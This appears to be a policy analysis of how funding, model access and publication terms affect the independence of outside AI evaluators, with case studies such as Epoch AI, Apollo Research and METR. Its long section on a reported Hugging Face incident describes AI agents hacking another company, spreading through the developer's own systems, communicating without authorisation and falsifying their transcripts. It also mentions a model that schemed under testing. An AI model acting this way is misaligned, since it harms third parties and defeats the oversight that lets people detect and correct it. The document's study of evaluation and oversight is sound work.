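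Some audit firms worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully about the treatment plants than about the others. This shows that the arrangement changed the firms' behaviour, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the treatment group happened to get more honest auditors.

If auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit when 59% were, they missed nearly nine in ten violations. The government in the earlier example could tolerate a softening rate of only about 31%.

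The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment, because random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks were introduced together and each could have helped. The higher fee may have helped simply because many plants had been paying too little for proper measurements. An AI evaluator with a small budget could produce an unreliable report for the same reason, whoever funded it.

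There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. A pollution reading is a single number with a legal limit, so auditors in Gujarat knew their clients wanted a reading below that limit. AI developers often have no legal threshold to stay under. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also publish under their own names and depend on their reputation among researchers, whereas few people outside the regulator saw a Gujarat audit.

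Other differences could make the problem worse for AI evaluations. Gujarat's regulator could send someone to measure the same chimney again, but a government may have no access to the model version that an evaluator tested. AI evaluations also require more interpretation than instrument readings, which leaves more room for unconscious bias. The experiment gives good reason to suspect client-paid reports in general, but governments can't apply its figures to AI.

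### Sponsored drug trials

The body of evidence from medicine is much larger but less conclusive. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The papers compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
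|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |

If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding had favourable results on effectiveness, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. This limits the comparison with AI, because most commissioned evaluations that governments care about test for dangers.

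Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were broadly similar to others on the standard checks for bias, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But a sponsor can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by choosing the question, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a competitor's. The results and conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often, which suggests that some of the favourable slant entered when researchers wrote up their findings.

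Both problems could arise in AI evaluation. A developer can commission a test of a capability its model lacks, and a summary can sound more reassuring than the data behind it. A government that checked only the technical quality of the testing would miss both.

These comparisons are observational. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, and those drugs would produce more favourable results whoever funded the trials. A comparison of paid and unpaid AI evaluators would have a similar problem, since developers may hire firms to study different models or questions from those that unpaid evaluators study.

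### FrontierMath and the OpenAI money

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, introduced in November 2024 to measure AI systems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI first disclosed this publicly on 20 December 2024. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for the previous best models.

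Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

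No evidence emerged that OpenAI's money had influenced the problems or that OpenAI had trained on them. When Epoch AI ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, much lower than OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set-up or a different selection of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. But Epoch AI did publish the lower score even though OpenAI had paid it. The late disclosure harmed readers, who could not take the funding into account for a few weeks.

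Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists its work for companies. Its work for OpenAI includes the original FrontierMath benchmark and, in 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to open problems. The page also lists Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, investment firms and governments. Epoch AI says that before accepting a project it asks whether it will have full editorial independence, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access. The page gives the amounts donors contributed but not the value of the contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on any one client.

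### Who pays the other evaluators

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, makes the most explicit case for charging developers. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should model themselves on larger, established industries. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

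At least one of Apollo's evaluations went badly for the developer. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version of the model, found that it schemed at high rates and advised against releasing it. Apollo published its payment policy six months later, so the policy doesn't establish whether Anthropic paid for that evaluation. A developer also has less to lose from reporting a problem in an early version than in the product it is about to sell. Still, Apollo depends on developers' business and gave Anthropic about the most adverse verdict an evaluator can give, which Anthropic then published.

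Some evaluators have investors as well as clients. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Irregular, which tests models' offensive hacking abilities, raised $80 million in 2025, according to TechCrunch, and its work appears in evaluations of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Investors expect growth, and most of the possible growth for an evaluator of advanced models comes from a handful of developers. An investor-backed evaluator that also sold tests to banks, hospitals or governments would depend less on any one developer.

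METR refuses payment for its risk assessments. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, but even over three years, $71 million would be nearly $24 million a year.

Developers do give METR free tokens, the units in which they charge for the use of their models. A theft showed how much these can be worth. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had granted for free. METR did not notice at first because it was used to running large evaluations, and there was no natural limit on spending because METR was not paying for the credits.

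At the thieves' rate of use, a year's use would have cost about $10 million, or roughly three-quarters of METR's 2024 contributions. METR has not published what its own use would cost. Still, an evaluator can truthfully report that it receives no money from a developer while receiving a benefit that would take up much of its budget if it had to buy it.

METR refuses fees from developers but accepts free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Apollo, by contrast, accepts fees for a defined job but refuses additional grants from clients. Apollo would lose income if a developer withdrew its contract, and METR would lose a tool it also uses for unrelated work if a developer withdrew its free access. A government therefore learns less than it might expect from being told that an evaluator is unpaid. A useful disclosure would state the approximate market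 value of the free access and what the evaluator used it for.

### A simulation of the market

Researchers have begun to simulate the AI evaluation market, partly because experiments on it are hard to run. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, from October 2026, models six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In some runs, language models make these organisations' strategic decisions. The paper also describes the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators sell services to the developers they assess.

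Such a simulation could in principle explore evaluator capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to judge. The paper's case study instead varies whether the evaluator publishes or withholds a benchmark's contents. The researchers also set many of the model's parameters by hand, and they describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions. If someone added a parameter for how strongly fees influence an evaluator, the simulation could show what would follow from that assumption, such as whether lenient evaluators would drive out strict ones, but not whether the assumption was true.

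### Is donated money better?

Defenders of paid evaluation point out that companies pay their financial auditors too, and few people conclude that audited accounts are worthless. But payment is tolerable in financial auditing because auditors work under professional standards, and regulators inspect their work and can punish them. AI evaluation largely lacks these safeguards. A developer that dismisses an evaluator after a harsh report usually doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

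Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, two policy fellows who favour a pooled fund, call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising makes "insufficient" harder to defend in the case of the best-known evaluator, and money may no longer be its main constraint. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the sums it has raised. Smaller evaluators may well still be short of both money and researchers.

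An evaluator can also depend heavily on a single donor. Of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI gives amounts, about 96% came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Such an evaluator does not depend on developers for its core funding, but it would struggle without its main donor.

Donors also have interests and opinions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many supposedly independent evaluators rely on charities whose wealthy backers have also invested in AI companies. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the oil industry's safety evaluators. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR has received donations on that fund's recommendation.

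Bak-Coleman uses the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that standard, a connection can matter even if it never changes a finding. But his evidence is a map of connections, which he describes as incomplete, and he gives no example of a report that a donor softened. A donor also has much less say than a client over any particular report, since the donor typically doesn't commission it or decide who writes the next one.

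The direction of any bias from donations is also uncertain. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring findings. But many of the same donors give because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator might hope to please them with alarming findings. When a developer has paid for a reassuring report, a government can discount it because it knows the evaluator had an incentive to reassure. It often doesn't know which findings a donor would prefer, so it has no obvious way to correct for bias and would do better to check whether evaluators with different funders agree.

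### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

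This is the AI proposal closest to what worked in Gujarat, because the fund both chooses and pays the evaluators. The money looks adequate, since five companies each paying $30 million a year would give the fund $150 million, about twice what METR raised in its six months. But the plants in Gujarat could not opt out, whereas a developer that disliked the evaluators could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. The evaluators would therefore still have a reason to keep the developers content as a group.

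Other details of the proposal would need work. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding and convene the founding members, which would give an association of developers a large part in writing the rules. Basing developers' contributions on capital spending is also awkward, because a developer that rents computing power instead of building data centres could train very large models and owe little.

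When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, it said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Governments could pay evaluators directly. Thurnherr and colleagues describe grants to outside organisations as a flexible way to build up the field, but one that gives the government less control over quality. Joint work with contractors gives it more oversight but requires more coordination.

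Even if developers keep paying, a third body could assign the evaluators. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, which no rule about fees can do. Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, whereas in AI only two or three organisations may be able to test for a given danger. Choosing at random between even two would help, because neither could improve its chance of getting the next job by pleasing the developer.

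Developers would have legitimate objections to some assignments, since an evaluator with weak security could leak an unreleased model. But a broad right to object would let the developer choose its evaluator by elimination. The third body could settle security objections in advance, when it approves its list of evaluators, and allow objections after the draw only for a new and specific problem.

### Other services and shares

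Banning evaluators from selling other services to the developers they evaluate would prevent an evaluation from being a small part of a larger business relationship. A consultancy could adapt by doing its advisory work for other clients. The ban would be harder on a small research organisation that builds tests for developers and also scores their models. A narrower ban might prevent an organisation from evaluating a developer for a year or two after selling it something else. For consistency, it should also cover large gifts of tokens from the developer for general research, since these too create a relationship beyond the evaluation.

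Shares pose a similar problem for individuals. Many skilled evaluators have worked for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. This rule is easy to adopt and clearly sensible, but an organisation cannot recuse itself from its own investments. Epoch AI, for example, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that gains would help it in the scenarios where its work matters most. An organisation could instead sell such shares or hold a broad index fund in which no developer has much weight. A recusal rule for staff would also not cover the donors whom Bak-Coleman criticises.

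### Back-checks

Back-checks, in which a government repeats some evaluations, make leniency riskier without changing who pays the evaluator. An evaluator profits from deliberately softening a report only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss. If a government repeats one evaluation in five and always detects softening when it checks, the loss must be more than five times the gain to deter it. Deterring an evaluator from softening a report to keep a $500,000 contract would therefore require a potential loss of more than $2.5 million. Temporary removal from a government's list of acceptable evaluators might cost that much if developers cared about the list, and very little otherwise.

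A back-check may also correct unconscious bias, because it shows sincere evaluators where their results differ from someone else's. But AI models are harder to back-check than chimneys because their outputs vary randomly. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 40% of the time, and both the evaluator and the government run it 50 times. By chance alone, their measured success rates will differ by up to about 19 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. An evaluator could therefore shift a result by 10 points with little risk of detection. With 1,000 attempts each, the chance difference shrinks to about 4 points, but the government's check then costs as much as the original test.

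Governments could reduce that cost by rescoring the evaluator's saved transcripts, which requires no new runs and so avoids chance variation between runs. Rescoring would expose lenient marking and selective exclusion of runs, provided the evaluator handed over every transcript, including those from excluded runs. If a government suspected that the evaluator had made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, it would have to run the model itself, and the developer would have to keep the tested version available.

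## What does an unpaid evaluator still depend on the developer for?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. Before release, only the developer can supply the model. It also holds the logs of what the model did in training and testing, and it employs the people who can explain them. A developer that provides this access for one evaluation can refuse it for the next.

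### How access can sway an evaluator

Access to models can be harder to replace than money. Donors can make up for a lost fee, as METR's fundraising shows, but they can't supply an unreleased model. If a leading developer denied access to an evaluator that specialises in testing before release, the evaluator would have to give up part of its work.

An evaluator may feel pressure to soften a report for unselfish reasons. If they believe that outside testing makes AI safer, they may worry that a harsh report would make developers less willing to allow it. Softening a sentence could then seem responsible. Rules about fees, shares and gifts don't address this motive because it doesn't depend on personal gain.

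A developer would also look bad if it ended cooperation straight after a critical report, especially if it had promised outside scrutiny. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access for the August review. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and a developer could probably drop a lesser-known one without anyone noticing.

Limited access can distort a result even when the evaluator is under no pressure. In the earlier example, a clean report lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 2.3%. If limited access cut the test's detection rate from 80% to 40%, a clean report would lower the chance of danger only to 6.6%, the same figure as when the evaluator softened half of its adverse findings on dangerous models. A government that checked only the evaluator's honesty would still give the report too much weight.

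### What developers ration

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into the model, time, and information about the model. They argue that more access reduces both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and false positives, where it overestimates one. Most restrictions probably cause more false negatives, since an evaluator can't find what an unavailable method would have revealed.

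An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for time with the model. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, using existing prompts and benchmarks. They usually can't design new tests, build software to help the model with a task, or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

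An evaluator with short access is most likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 200 attempts. An evaluator with time for 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of never seeing it happen. With 600 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. More time also lets the evaluator check whether an alarming result was a fluke. But the developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

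Depending on the version tested, an evaluation can make the final model look safer or more dangerous than it is. An early version may lack abilities that the final model has, or have faults that the developer later fixes. If safeguards are on during testing, the model may refuse a dangerous request that it could have answered, and the evaluator may mistake the refusal for inability. Testing without them gives a better estimate of what the model could do, but overstates the danger to the public as long as the safeguards hold. An evaluator who can test both ways can tell how much of the safety comes from the model's limits and how much from safeguards that someone might break.

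The model's visible reasoning helps answer the same question. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It matters most for models that customers can fine-tune, since a malicious customer could bring out the same abilities. ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and many evaluators still don't get fine-tuning access.

A developer's internal documents help an evaluator decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If the developer discloses that the training data included a lot of virology, the evaluator knows to test the model on virology. If it shares the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), the evaluator can see whether a refusal came from those instructions. A developer may also share as little as a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results,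 which was useful but required taking OpenAI's word for it.

Developers also limit evaluators' access to staff. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an agreement announced in November lets Apollo Research work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. An employee with doubts about a model may therefore never speak to Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

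### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three Access Levels (ALs). These are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
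| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal signals and can fine-tune the model | Substantial, such as testing methods and the safeguards' measured performance | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal evaluation reports | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

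Access can include the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without safeguards and still count as black-box. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which seemed fairly generous, was therefore still black-box on the model side, unless OpenAI also allowed something that METR did not mention. A government that reads "extensive access" in a system card should ask which of these permissions the access included.

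Charnock and colleagues think more access of one kind can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with little time could use log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word, to get more reliable estimates from fewer attempts. But some problems need a particular kind of access. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off, and an evaluator who can only send prompts might never find the trigger, even after reading every document about the training data.

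Charnock and colleagues derived the levels from published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not test how many more dangers evaluators find at AL2 than at AL1, so a government can use the levels to compare the terms of two evaluations but not to calculate their error rates.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Someone with grey-box access could work out commercially valuable details of a model's design, and a leaked record of how an evaluator defeated the safeguards would help criminals. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of what each visitor opened. If they are right, security concerns more often justify setting conditions on access than refusing it.

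### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident. The resulting 91-page report, published on 26 August, shows how much an unpaid evaluator can learn when a developer cooperates, and how many decisions the developer still makes.

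*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for its models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. They covered which models had taken part, what instructions the models had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, about whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the most likely to produce a mitigating explanation.

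METR had wanted a broader investigation than the agreement covered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators should establish the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but not training, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its remedies were adequate.

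OpenAI also set a narrow period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude the agents' unauthorised communication in training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

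### Two days that became six

OpenAI first invited the team for two days. It then asked them back twice.

| Visit | What the team had | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full record of the agents' messages came late on the final day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and answers about how OpenAI had chosen them | A much better picture, but from only about 30% of the relevant activity |
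| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | An account based on a little over 90% of the relevant activity |

Between the first two visits, the team sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. It also offered to proceed without that data if it could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, explaining that reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time. If OpenAI had stopped there, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the activity it was about.

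The team estimated how much was missing by picking random messages and looking for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack, a sample so small that coverage could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them, which put coverage at about 30% after allowing for missed matches. It invited the team back to see a more complete set. OpenAI deserves some credit for the invitation, since its own check had made the gap harder to dismiss.

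If the early transcripts had been a random 30% of the activity, the team would have had about a 34% chance of missing every instance of a behaviour that occurred three times. With a random 90%, the chance would have been 0.1%. But OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were probably better evidence about the attack than about anything else the agents did. The team did not learn until its last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

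Cotra later said that the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which reprints a New York Times article. She said they didn't understand some of the main points, such as how the agents organised themselves, until the final day. A seventh day might therefore have added to their findings.

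Even with more days, the team could not have read all the transcripts itself. Many ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them. The team had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, and it depended on OpenAI for those too. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that had been blocking the analysis.

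The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Another company's model might have done this less, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its confidential logs.

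The team's access was uneven on Charnock and colleagues' scale. It saw unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and talked to nine researchers at some length, which is more than most evaluators get. But it could not prompt the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had shut that model down after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could therefore study what the model had done but not test what it would do if, for example, the task were possible or the instructions clearer.

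### Redactions and a footnote

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. It also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, some of which the authors accepted. The authors state at the top that OpenAI made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except those noted in the text.

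The clearest evidence that access can influence an unpaid evaluator is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They acknowledge that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

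Treating this admission as proof of a softened report would be unfair, because most evaluators probably have the same worry and few have disclosed it so plainly. But the footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so a reader can't tell whether the authors dropped an adjective or left out a finding they thought marginal. Without the earlier drafts, nobody outside can check their assurance that the conclusions remained intact.

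### What the critics and OpenAI made of it

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. He was criticizing the investigation's scope, which OpenAI had decided, rather than his colleague's work.

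Members of Congress objected to how OpenAI used the report. Representative Greg Casar (2026) had asked OpenAI in August to release the agents' logs. OpenAI did not release them and instead pointed him to the commissioned METR and Redwood investigation, among other documents. Casar answered that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He also listed unanswered questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission.

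Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI a week later whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested. The published timeline already shows that OpenAI did not provide the broader data when the team first proposed it, and later provided most, but not all, of what a revised proposal asked for. Blumenthal also wrote that other researchers had since found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. This doesn't contradict the report by Wijk and colleagues, who were not asked to look for activity elsewhere, but anyone who treated their report as a full account of the agents' behaviour would have been badly misled.

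One commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could redact it, withdraw the free credits or not invite METR next time. Another reader accepted that the investigation was limited but still thought it much better than having only OpenAI's version.

The second reader's view is more convincing. If OpenAI had completely controlled the report, it probably would not have disclosed that some 700 agents joined an attack on another company, or explained how little the investigators could see at first. OpenAI's influence shows mainly in what the team could investigate. The report is good evidence about one week in July, but calling it an independent investigation of the incident would claim too much without saying which part of the incident it covers.

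OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had invited the researchers in, supported publication and would use the experience to improve future investigations. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent and described the staff they dealt with as forthcoming. METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's data, and OpenAI writes in its own technical report that their assessment informed its analysis, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. METR and Redwood also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

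### What a government can infer from such a report

A government can give the most weight to what the investigators saw happen. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of agents that joined the attack, and the raw messages support the finding. There is reason for some caution about the exact figures, because AI agents did much of the counting and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

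Findings that something did not happen are weaker. By 13 July, Wijk and colleagues had seen no case in which an agent succeeded in altering its transcript after the fact. That finding covers only the transcripts they had and the dates they could examine, and the agents later gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. A government shouldn't conclude from it that no agent succeeded. The report also offers no evidence on whether OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate.

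The investigators depended on OpenAI's word for several facts. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, that it had erased an earlier set of the agents' messages on 6 July, and that the investigators had missed no critical steps between 26 June and that date. These statements may well be true, but a government that relied on them would be relying on the developer, even if it read them in an evaluator's report.

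A government could fill some of the gaps without entering OpenAI's offices. It could ask OpenAI for the private version of the report, which has more quotations, and for the drafts, which would show what changed after each round of comments. It could also compare the account with Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July. This supports the end date OpenAI chose for the attack, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's logs.

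Evaluators can fill other gaps only with secure access to OpenAI's systems. They would need the original logs to check how OpenAI selected the transcripts or to find out what the agents did after 13 July, and the training data and earlier versions of the model to investigate where the behaviour came from. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told the New York Times that safety assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

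Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that no US agency at the time had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

Such a body would need to act before the evidence disappeared. OpenAI encrypted the main model when shutting it down, so an evaluator with the authority to have it restored could, in principle, still run the experiments that Wijk and colleagues could not. If OpenAI deleted the model, an evaluator given access later could not run them.

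## Who decides what the public and the government can read?

An evaluator's agreement with the developer largely determines who else can read the findings. Developers control publication in five main ways, from strongest to weakest: a ban on disclosure, a right to approve the full text, a summary written by the developer, a right to redact certain information, and advance notice of publication. Many agreements combine two or three.

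### From a ban to a week's notice

OpenAI's contract excerpts prohibit the evaluator by default from disclosing its results or the terms of the agreement. Under that default, the evaluator can't tell a government what it found or what restrictions it accepted, so the government would have to ask OpenAI for the contract.

One of the excerpts allows disclosure in some cases. Confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, though by then newer models will probably have replaced the one tested. Non-commercial research on a version OpenAI has released to the public is exempt, so an evaluator could repeat its test after release and report that result, but not how an earlier version behaved. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A government could therefore obtain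 a report if it had the legal power to demand it, but without that power it would be asking the evaluator to break its contract.

OpenAI can lift the ban by approving a text after reviewing it for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its examples of work published after such a review include METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1. Checking for accuracy is useful because an evaluator may have misunderstood how a model works. But a developer that disputes a finding can also block it by refusing approval, and nobody outside could then judge who was correct.

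Anthropic had a similar power in the spring of 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto publication of the review altogether, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, since anyone who knew about the review would have noticed if it never appeared.

Some evaluators publish nothing, so the developer's summary in the system card is the only account of their work. The developer decides which findings to mention and how much space to give them. A developer's summary can differ from the original, as it did for METR's November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main figures. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the study the same day in a post that appears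 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

| Subject | METR's study | McCandlish's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times | AI is speeding up research, but it is hard to say exactly how much |
| AI's share of the acceleration | About 80%, very uncertain | No figure |
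| Outlook | No evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but little confidence in this | The pace could, by default, accelerate further |
| Redactions | Anthropic removed most of the most useful evidence | Anthropic "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder to check |

McCandlish's summary is compatible with the study, and he was frank about the redactions. But a government that read only his post would not learn that METR had estimated a doubling, and a twofold acceleration is the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. A social media post is also less formal than a system card. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR at least signed off on the summary of its work in the system card.

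A developer with a right of redaction can remove particular information from the report the evaluator writes. How much it can remove depends on the agreement. Anthropic can make only narrowly defined redactions to its embedded evaluators' reports, but for the November study it could redact any non-public information, which could include almost everything METR learned inside the company. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them.

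In the weakest form of review, the developer sees the text before publication but can't change it. It can still point out mistakes, warn that a passage would help criminals, or prepare a public reply.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, combined advance notice with redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

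None of the four companies had the right to approve the public text, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they offered. The lack of an approval right probably mattered more in a joint report than in a report on one company, because a company with a veto could have blocked findings about its competitors as well as itself.

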